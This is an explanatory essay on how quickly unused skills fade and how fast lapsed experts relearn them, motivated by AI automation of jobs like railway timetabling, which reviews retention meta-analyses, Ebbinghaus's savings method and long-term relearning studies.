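# How fast unused skills fade and what it takes to retrain lapsed experts

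## What skill decay is and how it is measured

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill after a period of little or no use. Psychologists began to measure forgetting in the 1880s and turned to practical skills in the early 1900s. Much of the later research comes from armed forces and hospitals, where staff may have to perform a procedure at short notice, years after they last practised it. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) gives the example of doctors who learn during residency to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe, but over the next five years may see only two patients who need one.

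AI could leave whole professions out of practice. Suppose a railway lets an AI system draw up its timetables, and the planners who used to do it take other jobs. If the railway wants people to do the work again ten years later, how long will they take to become competent?

How soon a railway can reopen its planning office depends on how much skill former planners still have on their first day back (the retained level), how much practice would restore the rest (the relearning time), and how many former planners there still are. Memory research covers the first two. The number of former planners depends on ages and careers, and it can matter more than how well they remember the work. Suppose the railway needs 40 planners and finds 35 lapsed experts, people who once performed the skill at a professional standard and have since stopped. If each needs six weeks of refresher training, the training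 that brings a lapsed expert back to the required standard, the office can reopen within a couple of months. If the railway finds only five, it must train 35 newcomers, who never held the skill, and the reopening date depends on how long the original training takes.

Writers on automation often speak of deskilling, which is skill decay caused by a tool taking over the work that exercised a worker's skill.

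### Kinds of skill

A perceptual-motor skill is the ability to guide movement by what one sees or feels, as in steering a car. A procedural skill is a learned way of doing something, which a person demonstrates by performing it. Tatel contrasts procedural skill with knowledge of facts, giving the example of a novice cook who has memorised every step of a difficult recipe but still cannot prepare it well under time pressure. A cognitive skill involves reasoning, judging, planning or diagnosing, such as working out from a noise why a car will not start.

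The labels overlap, and researchers define them differently. Tatel counts a skill as procedural only if performing it involves a non-verbal movement, so reciting the recipe aloud would not qualify. His figures therefore apply more directly to a pilot's manual skills than to a planner's judgement. Stothard and Nicholson's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* (2001), a study for the Australian Army, uses a scheme that splits a military task into knowledge (recalling the relevant facts), decision (working with those facts) and execution (the movements themselves), and most professional work involves all three.

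Researchers also distinguish discrete tasks, often called "closed-looped", from continuous tasks, often called "open-looped". A discrete task consists of separate steps with a clear start and end, like running through a checklist or taking a rifle apart. A continuous task requires constant adjustment, like keeping a sight on a moving target.

How far practice has gone also matters. Stothard and Nicholson describe the usual three stages of learning through one psychologist's account of driving a car with manual gears. At first he had to recall each gear position and each movement of the clutch. Later he connected the steps and stopped making errors. In the final, automatic stage, he could change gear while holding a conversation and watching the traffic. Overlearning is practice that continues after a person can perform the task correctly. Tatel thinks most people never reach the automatic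 stage during training, which is a good reason to be cautious about applying results from trainees to people with twenty years in a job.

### How a retention study works

To measure skill decay, experimenters first train people to a set standard, called the criterion, such as two runs without an error. After a period without practice, they test how much of the skill remains. The time between the last practice and the test is called the retention interval. In the more informative studies, they also retrain people to the original standard and count the hours or trials this takes. Swift, an early experimenter whose work Tatel describes, tested himself. He practised typing for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, then retrained for 11 days and compared the two learning curves.

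Skill decay can be measured by how well people perform on their first attempt after a break or by how many trials they need to retrain, and the two measures can rank the same people differently. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of retention research, describes a study of instrument flying in which one group had five training trials and another had ten. After 120 days the ten-trial group flew better on its first attempt, but it needed more trials than the five-trial group to get back to its own level at the end of training, presumably because it had more to regain. In another experiment in Gawron's review, with only four subjects, experience made a modest difference on the first test and a marked one a short while later. Gawron also cites a 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, who concluded that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half as many trials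 as they had originally needed.

The right measure of skill decay depends on the situation. If an AI system stops mid-shift and a person must take over at once, only performance on the first attempt matters. If managers can plan the person's return over several months, relearning time is more useful, and a poor first day is acceptable. Some psychologists explain why people can perform poorly at first but relearn quickly by distinguishing how well a memory is stored from how easily it comes to mind.

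The first test is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, testing is also practice, so when a person tracks a target for ten minutes, her average over the session mixes what she had kept with what she has just relearned. Tatel suspects that this may make continuous tasks look better retained than they are, since each trial repeats the same movement so many times. Second, people can trade speed for accuracy. A returning typist who slows down to avoid mistakes will show a loss in words per minute and perhaps none in errors, and the experimenter cannot easily tell whether her skill or her strategy has changed.

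### Savings

The oldest measure of relearning is savings, the share of the original learning time or trials that a person does not need the second time:

savings = (original time − relearning time) ÷ original time

Someone who took 100 hours to learn a skill and 20 hours to relearn it has savings of (100 − 20) ÷ 100, or 80%. Savings of 100% mean that no relearning was needed, and savings of zero mean that relearning took as long as the original learning. Savings are negative if relearning takes longer.

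The savings measure comes from *Memory* (1885) by the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who experimented only on himself. In 163 double tests in 1879 and 1880, he learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables, usually eight rows to a test, until he could recite each row twice without an error. He relearned them to the same standard after an interval of between about 20 minutes and 31 days. He then calculated the time saved as a percentage of the original learning time, after subtracting the time taken by the recitations themselves from that original time.

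Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 lists of syllables that followed the sound patterns of Dutch. The paper compares his savings, in per cent, with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of a German replication from 1991.

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
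|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 54.4 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 43.2 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| 2 days | 27.8 | 36.5 | 28.6 | 23.0 |
| 6 days | 25.4 | 30.9 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

All four people lost about half or more of the benefit of their first learning within about an hour, then lost the rest slowly. Ebbinghaus lost only about 13 percentage points between the first day and the thirty-first. Dros's value after 31 days, 4.1%, is unusually low. He had learned all the lists for that interval near the start of the experiment, when he learned faster. Murre and Dros correct for his later slowdown and get 13.7%, which is still below the others.

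Ebbinghaus's method can be applied to professional skills, but the rate of forgetting he found should not be. He chose material with as little meaning as he could find and stopped as soon as he had barely mastered it. A planner or a surgeon has practised meaningful work for thousands of hours.

Even in this simple setting, the number of syllables Dros could reproduce after a single reading of each row fell much less steeply with time than his savings did. Murre and Dros illustrate how far recall and savings could differ with the extreme case of a person who can learn a row in one pass but always forgets it within ten minutes. An ordinary recall test a day later would give 0%, while savings would be 100%, because one pass was enough both times.

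Psychologists largely dropped the method in the twentieth century, partly because scores were unreliable when people had to relearn to perfection. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure of* *memory performance*, defend it with a short proof. Let each hour of study add the same amount v to the strength of a memory, so that L hours produce a strength of vL. After a time t only a fraction f(t) of it remains. Relearning for L_t hours must make up the difference:

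vL × f(t) + v × L_t = vL

Dividing by vL and rearranging gives f(t) = (L − L_t) ÷ L, which is the savings formula. Savings would then equal the fraction of the memory retained, however long the original training lasted.

The proof works only if every hour of practice adds the same amount. That seems to hold for Ebbinghaus's syllables, where Murre and Chessa's predictions from his earlier practice accounted for 99.75% of the variance in his relearning times. It is doubtful for most skills, because gains in speed normally shrink as practice goes on. Suppose the first 50 of 100 training hours take a trainee to 90% of the final standard, and the last 50 add the remaining 10%. If she later slips back to 90% and relearns at her original pace, she needs 50 hours, so her savings are 50% even though her performance fell by only a tenth.

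### Effect size

Studies measure skill in different units, including seconds, errors, points and distance from a target, so researchers can't average their results directly. To pool studies, they convert each loss into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores between people). *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results this way, and *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344.

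Suppose a class of typists finishes training at an average of 60 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 50 a year later. The loss is (60 − 50) ÷ 10, so d = 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typist at the 90th percentile finished training 1.28 standard deviations above the average, at about 73 words a minute. After losing one standard deviation, she types about 63, which would have put her at about the 61st percentile at the end of training. A typist who finished training at the average falls to about the 16th percentile on the same scale. If everyone in the class declined equally, the first typist is still at the 90th percentile among her classmates.

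The size of d depends on how much learners differ from each other as well as on how much they forget. In a class with a standard deviation of 5 words a minute, a loss of 10 words a minute gives d = 2, but the same loss gives a smaller d in a class whose speeds vary more. d also does not show how many hours of retraining people need.

### Half-life and the shape of the curve

A skill's half-life is the time it takes to lose half of it. The half-life is constant only if people lose the same proportion of their remaining skill each year, as on an exponential curve. On a straight line, they lose the same amount each year until nothing remains. On a power-law curve, they lose skill quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

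The choice matters little inside the period that researchers have observed and a great deal outside it. Suppose that people score 100 at the end of training and 80 a year later. All three curves can pass through both points:

| Time since last practice | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90 | 89 | 84 |
| 1 year | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 years | 60 | 64 | 76 |
| 5 years | 0 | 33 | 70 |
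| 10 years | 0 | 11 | 66 |

The straight line is 100 − 20t, the exponential is 100 × 0.8^t and the power curve is 100 × (1 + 12t)^−0.087, with t in years. At six months the curves lie within six points of each other, a gap that a small study could easily miss. At ten years the straight line has reached zero, while the power curve still retains two-thirds of the skill. The skill halves after 2.5 years on the straight line, 3.1 years on the exponential and about 240 years on the power curve, which is far longer than a human lifetime. The power curve also depends on the unit of time used to build it. This one counts months; if it counted years and still passed through 80 after the first year, the score after ten years would be 46 instead of 66.

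Many studies have measured how people forget facts and word lists, but they disagree about the shape of the forgetting curve. Wixted and Ebbesen (1991), in *On the Form of Forgetting*, found that a power curve fit better than five alternatives, including a straight line and an exponential. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 formulas to 210 published data sets and could not choose between the best four, which included the power curve. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, reviewed 916 data sets and found that the power curve was not the most frequent best fit, and that a straight line was among the three shapes that covered the widest range of data. Radvansky's earlier work with Fisher suggests that forgetting can be linear because people rebuild well-learned material from the parts they still remember. If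 skills also faded in a straight line, losses would continue at the same rate over long intervals instead of slowing, but the 2024 review excluded procedural memory.

Averages can also mislead, because a group's average skill can follow a curve that no member follows. Suppose half of a group loses 50% of its remaining skill each year and the other half loses 5%. The average falls to 72.5% of its starting level after one year. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 4% after ten years, but it is 30%, because by then nearly all the remaining skill belongs to the slow forgetters. This matters to the railway because it could recall the slow forgetters first.

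Stothard and Nicholson showed that assuming the wrong decay curve can distort estimates of training time. They simulated an army that trains whenever proficiency drops below a minimum and stops when it reaches a maximum. With straight-line decay, keeping soldiers at a low standard took as much training time as keeping them at a high one, a result they thought unlikely. With exponential decay, doubling the required standard more than doubled the training time. The curves in the simulation were hypothetical. They concluded from the literature that a power curve fitted forgetting best, but warned that it may not describe how experts retain skills and that few researchers had studied what happens when people learn, lose and relearn a skill.

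Even a well-chosen curve plots skill only against time, and Rubin and Wenzel point out that what happens during that time matters more. There is no reason to expect the same skill from a planner who has spent ten years checking an AI system's timetables and one who has spent them running a café.

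## The case that unused skills fade within about a year

The strongest evidence that skills fade quickly comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many retention studies. In three of them, from 1998, 2013 and 2025, people lost much of a trained skill within months of their last practice. In the latest and largest, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman estimate that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for measures that mix the two. If the same were true of a railway's planners, leaving timetabling to AI for two years would make them little better than beginners.

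### What the pooled studies found

In their abstract, Arthur and colleagues report a skill loss of 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year. About 88% of the results they pooled came from laboratories.

A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that after a year, the average person scores worse than about 92% of trainees did at the end of the course. Arthur and colleagues describe this as performing "at less than 92% of their performance level", which is a much milder claim and seems to be a mistake.

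The results for each interval are less orderly than the abstract suggests. The table below shows them next to Tatel's re-run, which applied the 1998 method to studies published up to that year but kept only skills that involve movement. His column covers measures of accuracy. Losses are in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

| Time without practice | All skills, 1998 analysis | Movement skills, re-run |
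|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | −0.02 (3) | not included |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 column, people lose a full standard deviation within a week, and after that the losses show no steady trend. The loss after more than a year is 1.27 rather than 1.4, perhaps because Arthur and colleagues removed 11 outlying results before making the table. Across the eight rows, they report a correlation of 0.51 between the length of the interval and the size of the loss. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the first row, which contains three results, and across the other seven rows it is about 0.07.

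So the 1998 analysis is good evidence that people lose a lot of skill soon after training, but weak evidence that the loss keeps growing. Each row also covers different tasks and people, so the column doesn't show how any one skill changes over time.

The re-run has a clearer trend. People lost almost nothing in the first week and about 2.5 standard deviations after a year, although the one-year figure is based on only seven results. Tatel thinks the first-week figures in the two columns differ so much because the 1998 analysis included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget fast.

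Wang and colleagues published the second meta-analysis in 2013. It included only workplace training and laboratory studies designed to resemble it, and it shares only eight articles with the 1998 analysis. According to Tatel's summary, Wang and colleagues found a loss of 0.08 right after training and 0.71 after three to six months. Arthur and colleagues had found a loss of 1.39 over the same interval, so job-like training seems to produce more durable skills. Wang and colleagues had no results beyond six months.

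For the newest analysis, Tatel and a team of students screened 20,379 sources and kept 457. They required adult subjects, a task that involves movement, and two objective tests at least 24 hours apart. Tatel fitted a straight line to the losses over time in months, rather than grouping the intervals into categories. He gave more precise results more weight and fitted separate lines for accuracy, speed and mixed measures, because people can trade accuracy for speed and vice versa.

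The table combines the dissertation's figures with the half-lives from the 2025 article. Gains and losses are in standard deviations.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results used to fit the line | 829 | 267 | 180 |
| Average gain from training | 1.49 | 1.89 | 2.47 |
| Loss where the line starts (month zero) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Further loss per month | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
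| Half the gain lost after | 6.5 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| Whole gain lost just after | 15 months | 27 months | 30 months |

The dissertation and the article report the same monthly losses. Both draw on the same number of sources, but the article uses 1,344 results and the dissertation 1,352. The article also gives single half-lives, while the dissertation gives only ranges (six to nine months for accuracy, 12 to 15 for speed and nine to 12 for mixed measures). According to the dissertation's summary, the whole gain from training is lost between one and two and a half years afterwards. The article's abstract mentions only the half-lives.

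Individual studies of important skills can show losses just as severe. Tatel cites one in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

### Where the half-lives come from

The half-life for accuracy takes three numbers. The fitted line for the loss after t months is

loss = 0.25 + 0.08t

Training had raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations, and half of that is 0.745. Setting the loss equal to 0.745 gives

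t = (0.745 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 6.2 months

The article's figure of 6.5 is close enough that rounding and the slightly different set of results could explain the gap. The same calculation gives 13.4 months for speed and 10.9 months for mixed measures.

The half-life for accuracy depends heavily on the 0.25 loss at month zero, which makes up a third of the 0.745. Without it, the half-life would be over nine months. For mixed measures, the loss at month zero is 0.58, nearly half of the loss that defines the half-life. Without it, the half-life would be about 20 months instead of 11.

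The fitted line starts with a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation at time zero, most likely because people lose some skill in the first days after a course and then lose it more slowly. A straight line can't show that slowdown, so the fit puts the early drop into its starting point. The early drop matters for someone who finished a course last week, but it may not exist for a planner with 15 years in the job, because she has no freshly learned material to lose.

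The monthly losses are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 0.06 to 0.10, which puts the half-life between about five and eight months if the other two numbers are right. For speed, the interval is 0.02 to 0.11, so the half-life could be anywhere from seven months to more than three years.

The gain and the loss are also in different units. Both are in standard deviations, but the gain uses the spread of scores at the start and end of training, and the loss uses the spread at the end of training and at the later test. Suppose typists improve from 20 to 60 words a minute on a course and have slipped to 50 a year later. They have lost a quarter of their gain. But if beginners differ a lot, the standard deviation might be 10 words a minute for the gain and 5 for the loss. The gain is then 40 ÷ 10 = 4 and the loss is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so they seem to have lost half. If training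 instead makes people's scores more spread out, the share lost looks smaller than it is.

The gains and losses also come from different sets of studies, since many researchers did not report how people performed before training. Tatel advises readers to take the estimates of lost gains with "somewhat of a grain of salt", because the gains varied so much between the three measures. The mixed measures came mostly from medical and dental tasks, where beginners may start at a very low level.

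### Which skills fade fastest

The meta-analyses appear to contradict each other on whether a skill like the railway's planning fades quickly or slowly. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), which suggests that planning fades relatively quickly. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists the type and complexity of a task among the factors that may change the rate of decay. The dissertation found that people kept complex tasks better than simple ones, and real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. This suggests that timetabling, which is both complex and real-world, fades relatively slowly.

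The contradiction arises mostly because the teams counted different tasks. In the 1998 analysis, 83 of the 109 cognitive results came from tasks that exist only in laboratories, compared with 28 of the 69 physical results. More than half of the cognitive results came from one narrow kind of task, which was artificial, continuous and scored for accuracy. A laboratory puzzle that a student learned in an afternoon has little in common with timetabling. Only 26 cognitive results came from natural tasks, and Arthur and colleagues did not estimate the loss for these separately because they judged that such a small subgroup would give unstable figures.

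The 1998 review also excluded any study in which people rehearsed the task in their heads between tests, because it counted that as practice. Other psychologists had argued that cognitive skills should last longer than physical ones, since people can rehearse them without equipment. The review's result applies to people who don't rehearse, so a former planner who still works out connections in her head whenever she takes a train may keep her skill longer.

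Tatel and Ackerman's 2025 analysis included only tasks that require movement, so none are purely cognitive. Its comparison of complex and simple tasks is between, say, a surgical procedure and a sequence of button presses. Tatel rated each task from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on three scales: the number of separate steps, how much the steps need sequencing and timing, and how much conditions change during the task. Each extra point for the number of steps reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by 0.03 standard deviations. On mixed measures, all three scales made a difference of 0.06 or 0.07 per point. None of them had a statistically significant effect on speed.

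The 2013 analysis by Wang and colleagues found both patterns. People lost 0.35 on mainly cognitive tasks and improved by 0.23 on mainly physical ones. They also lost 0.50 on tasks with few steps and 0.26 on tasks with many. So a skill can fade faster because it is cognitive and slower because it is complex. Nobody has pooled enough studies of complex cognitive work to show which effect is larger for a planner.

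Even the complexity result is uncertain. In the 2013 analysis, tasks that needed more sequencing and timing faded faster, the reverse of what Tatel found on mixed measures. Real-world tasks also scored higher than laboratory tasks on all three of his complexity scales, so he could not tell whether complexity or the real-world setting explained why people retained them better. People may care more about intubating a patient than about pressing buttons in a laboratory, and so practise harder.

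#### Real-world tasks alone

A railway needs the rate for real-world tasks, not the average that includes laboratory ones. Tatel found that accuracy on laboratory tasks fell by 0.11 standard deviations a month more than accuracy on real-world tasks. The overall rate was 0.08, and real-world tasks supplied 67% of the results. If the overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by the number of results, real-world tasks lose about 0.044 a month and laboratory tasks about 0.154:

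0.67 × 0.044 + 0.33 × 0.154 ≈ 0.08

With the same starting loss and the same gain from training, a rate of 0.044 gives a half-life of about 11 months instead of six. This is a rough estimate and probably understates how fast skills fade. The longest intervals have the most influence on a fitted line, and many of the long studies are medical, so the overall rate of 0.08 may already be closer to the real-world rate than the weighting implies. Real-world tasks then lose between 0.04 and 0.08 a month, which gives a half-life for accuracy of six to 11 months.

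The estimates for particular occupations are less reliable. Accuracy on military and transport tasks fell by 0.16 a month less than on laboratory tasks, but that figure is based on only 66 results. By the same arithmetic, soldiers and drivers would lose no accuracy from one month to the next, which is hard to believe.

#### Occasional practice and familiar conditions

Some people in these studies used their skills a little during the gap. Medical students, for example, might have had access to a simulator or met a suitable patient on a placement. Where Tatel found signs of such practice, the monthly loss of accuracy was 0.06 smaller, which is most of the average loss of 0.08. He also counted an earlier retention test as practice, so even one test in the middle of a long gap may help. He found no such benefit for speed, and only 10% of the accuracy results involved occasional practice. If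 the benefit for accuracy holds up, a railway could keep much of its planners' accuracy by having them draw up a timetable by hand a few times a year.

The largest difference in the 1998 analysis was between tests under the original conditions and tests under changed ones. The loss averaged 0.94 when researchers tested people in the same place and in the same way as before, and 2.07 when something had changed. Only four results came from changed conditions, so the size of the gap means little. Changed conditions are still a real difficulty for the railway, because planners who return after ten years will find different software, and perhaps a different network.

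The old distinction between discrete and continuous tasks was less useful. Earlier reviewers concluded that people retain skill at continuous tasks better. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with losses of 1.04 for continuous tasks and 0.71 for discrete ones, and suspected this was because most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive. Tatel found a clear advantage for continuous tasks only on mixed measures. He points out that most occupational skills contain both kinds of task. A surgeon, for example, adjusts constantly during some steps of an operation and completes others as single, separate acts.

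### How far the straight line can be trusted

#### Few studies last longer than a year

The claim that skills fade within a year depends on studies that mostly ended within weeks. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week and 29 were longer than six months, including 14 longer than a year. He says more long studies are perhaps the field's greatest need, and accepts that having so few makes his estimates for long intervals less robust.

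He also left out the two longest intervals, 60 and 120 months, because they were so far beyond the next longest, 24 months, that they would have distorted the line. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating the monthly loss over a year or two, but they were the only results that could have tested the line over the periods that matter to the railway.

The line would have failed that test. At 120 months, it predicts an accuracy loss of almost ten standard deviations, but the scale of Tatel's accuracy chart, which still includes the omitted results, stops at around six.

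The line becomes implausible well before ten years. It predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations in accuracy after 24 months, more than the 1.49 that people gained in training. This would mean that someone who took a course and then did not practice for two years would perform worse than someone who had never taken it. The loss has to slow down at some point, and a straight line cannot show when.

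Tatel did try fitting curves, but for speed and mixed measures they fitted no better than a straight line. For accuracy they fitted better, but they implied that people regained skill over some period without practice. He reasonably rejected them because they made no theoretical or practical sense. But the upturn also points to a problem with the data. People don't get better by doing nothing, so the studies with longer intervals must have differed from the shorter ones in some other way, such as the tasks they used or the people who came back to be tested. Fitting a straight line to the same results makes that difference harder to see and doesn't correct for it.

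#### The interval explains little

How long people went without practice accounts for about 14% of the variation in results for accuracy, 5% for speed and 15% for mixed measures. Most of the remaining variation comes from real differences between studies rather than chance.

At one year, the line predicts a loss of 1.18 standard deviations in accuracy. The underlying losses in different studies vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.65, so if they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly zero and 2.5 standard deviations. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one skill. Some skills barely fade in a year and others are almost entirely lost, which is why other researchers have tried to predict decay task by task.

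#### Unpublished studies

On accuracy, losses in dissertations, technical reports and conference papers grew by 0.09 a month less than losses in journal articles. This unpublished work made up 16% of the accuracy results. By the same weighting as before, losses grew by a little over 0.09 a month in journals and hardly at all in unpublished work. Yet the average loss was, if anything, larger in unpublished work (0.53 against 0.35), which looks like an early drop followed by a plateau.

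Tatel gives two reasons not to worry much about publication bias. Researchers who test a training method would rather report that people kept the skill, so journals might understate losses as easily as exaggerate them. Unpublished studies may also be worse designed. Both reasons are plausible, but the main evidence for a half-life measured in months is that losses grow over time, and this pattern is strongest in the published studies.

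#### Trainees and veterans

The 2025 analysis included only studies with a score from the end of training and another from after the break. That rule excludes most experienced workers. A planner who leaves after 20 years has no test score from her last week at work, so nobody can calculate her loss in standard deviations. Most people with both scores are students and recruits who learned a skill on a course and then stopped using it.

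Some evidence suggests that veterans lose less. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in which overlearning moderately improved retention (d = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues describe a 1979 study by the psychologist Harry Bahrick in which people with earlier experience of the material retained more than newcomers, even though both groups had performed equally well at the end of training. Bahrick concluded that a final test score isn't enough to predict long-term retention. On that view, two planners who produce equally good timetables on their last day could have very different skills ten years later.

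The pooled studies neither confirm nor refute this. Arthur and colleagues had information on overlearning for only 30 of their results, and the amounts hardly varied. Tatel tested whether the number of practice trials made a difference and found no notable effect, but comparing ten trials with 50 reveals little about someone who has done the job every day for years.

#### Whether the real losses are larger

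Tatel argues that, if anything, his figures are too low. In more than a quarter of his results (378 of 1,352), people performed better after the break than before it. Many of those breaks were short, and the second test may have served as more practice. But 122 of the improvements came after more than a week, and he doubts that people improve by going that long without practice.

His main explanation is that people relearn during the test, which hides part of the loss when researchers average several attempts. Tatel used only the first attempt when researchers had reported it separately, but often they hadn't. In the article, he and Ackerman urge researchers to distinguish retention from relearning.

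He also suspects that people change their strategy. Of the 122 surprising improvements, 16 came from studies where the other measure got worse, so people had become faster but less accurate, or more accurate but slower. The monthly loss was also 0.08 larger when researchers scored accuracy but had told people to be fast, or both fast and accurate, than when the instructions matched the scoring. Instructions are unlikely to change how quickly a skill fades, so some of the measured decay is probably a change in how people chose to perform.

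His last explanation is unreported practice. A medical student whom researchers describe as out of practice may have used the skill several times on a ward, and a study that leaves this out will understate the loss.

These are good arguments that a first attempt after a long break goes worse than the averages imply, but they don't show that a lapsed expert would need a long time to recover.

Tatel compares returning to an unused skill to getting back on a bicycle. An adult who hasn't ridden for years wobbles at first but is soon riding smoothly. None of the three meta-analyses measured how long this initial period of poor performance lasts.

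## The case that well-learned skills last for decades and return quickly

A few researchers have retested people on skills they hadn't used for years, in one case for half a century, and then let them practise to see how quickly they recovered. Most started badly but recovered in a fraction of the time their original training had taken. If a railway's planners are like these subjects, those returning to timetabling after ten years away would struggle for the first few weeks and have little trouble after that.

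### Relearning after two to fifty years

Swift's typing is the only one of the early experiments that allows a rough calculation of savings. A German reviewer of his 1904 paper, in a journal's *Literaturbericht* (survey of new publications), puts his 50 days of practice at an hour a day of copying as many words as possible. If the last of his 11 days of retraining, after a gap of just over two years, brought him back to his old speed, his savings were

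(50 − 11) ÷ 50 = 78%

Tatel does not report what speed Swift had reached by then, so the true figure could be lower, or it could be higher if he had passed his old speed some days earlier. The reviewer describes a test subject, while Tatel describes Swift training himself. Either way, the evidence comes from one person with about 50 hours of practice.

Swift also taught two people to juggle two balls over 42 days. He tested both once a month for five months and again after 18 months, and he tested one of them a last time after six years. By then, four to five years had passed since that juggler's previous test, and each of the six earlier tests had provided a little practice.

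The longest follow-up is Hill's study of his own typing, which he learned in five months of daily practice. He measured how fast he could relearn it after 25 years without typing, and again 50 years after the original training, when he was over 80. Because he had relearned the skill at the first test, the second measured how well he retained a skill he had learned twice over about 25 years, rather than over 50 years without practice.

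Tatel doesn't say how many hours Hill or the jugglers spent relearning, so the time saved can't be calculated from his account. He reports only the general pattern in these early studies. People usually fell short of their old level on their first attempts after a break, then regained it in less time than they had originally needed to reach it.

Other typists have lost speed much sooner. Baddeley (1978) reports that postmen who had learned to type were about 30% slower when tested after one, three or nine months. This figure measures lost speed rather than relearning time, so Hill and the postmen could both be typical.

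#### Thirteen men after fifteen years

*Long-term retention of a simple motor skill* (Ammons, 1988) describes a better-controlled test at the University of Montana. Ammons traced men who had taken part in an experiment as students 14 to 18 years earlier, in which they tried to keep a stylus on a small brass target while a turntable carried it round once a second. They had practised for only 24 minutes, in three eight-minute periods with five-minute rests between them. Ammons telephoned 20 of the men, and 13 came back and repeated the same three periods.

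He compared them with two groups of 13 novices, one aged 18 to 22 and the other in their thirties, like the returning men. Both groups did the 24 minutes of practice and repeated it a week later. Everyone had the same amount of practice, and only the gap between sessions differed.

For the first eight minutes, the returning men improved slowly and steadily, as they had in their first eight minutes as students, though from a somewhat higher level. They were far behind the men who had been away for only a week. After a five-minute rest, they jumped to the same level as those men.

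How much had they kept? Ammons calculated several percentages from the same 13 men:

| What Ammons compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Practice time needed to reach their original best level, the second time against the first | 54% |
| Score in the first minute back, against the first minute of their last period as students | 63% |
| Score in the first eight minutes back, against their last period as students | 81% |
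| Score in the first eight minutes back, against the one-week groups | 76–77% |
| Score in the second eight minutes back, against the one-week groups | 94–95% |
| Best score in the second eight minutes, against the one-week groups | 99–100% |

Ammons calls all of these figures "savings," but only the first measures practice time saved. The men originally took 17.3 minutes to reach their best level and eight minutes to reach it again, a saving of 54% ((17.3 − 8) ÷ 17.3). The other rows compare scores. The table could be used to argue that skills fade, by quoting the 63%, or that they last, by quoting the 99%.

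Even the 54% may be too low, because the jump came only after the rest. The men practised for eight minutes because the schedule required it, and perhaps three minutes and a rest would have been enough. People usually do better on this task just after a rest than just before it, an effect called reminiscence. Ammons argued that the first period was poor because this boost fades over 15 years, not because the men had lost any learning, and that the boost returns as soon as people have practised a little and rested.

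His explanation fits the jump, but it is specific to a task in which rests matter a great deal. He also found that the returning men tired sooner. In the later periods, their scores fell faster than those of the men who had been away for a week.

Former planners will often be older than these men. In *Memories that last in old age*, Smith, Walton and colleagues timed 497 adults aged 18 to 95 on an unfamiliar hand-eye task. In a follow-up, people over 62 learned more slowly than younger adults, but those who had learned the task still retained it two years later, whatever their age. So age may lengthen a newcomer's training more than a lapsed expert's refresher.

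### Tracking and two-handed tasks

*Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972) is a review paid for by the American space programme because pilots and astronauts need skills that survive long gaps. The best-known study it covers is a 1962 experiment by Fleishman and Parker, who trained people on a complex tracking task that resembled part of flying and retested them after 1, 5, 9, 14 and 24 months.

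Two reviews describe the result slightly differently. Gardlin and Sitterley report no noticeable loss after two years. Gawron quotes a description of retention as "extremely great" but adds that performance dropped after the fourteenth month. Both could be right if the drop was small. Neither review gives the number of trials people needed to regain their earlier performance, though Gardlin and Sitterley write that performance improved rapidly with further practice in all the studies with gaps of up to two years.

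In a 1958 experiment, people lost a significant amount of skill over two years, but they could regain as much as 75% of the loss in the first five minutes of retraining.

#### Two pendulums after eight years

Most of these experimenters recorded a single score, such as time on target or words per minute, which can hide losses. Park, Dijkstra and Sternad (2013), in *Learning to never forget*, recorded the whole movement. They asked people with no musical training to swing a weighted pendulum in each hand, making three swings with one hand for every swing of the other. Each person practised for 20 sessions over seven to nine weeks, swinging for 3.75 hours in total.

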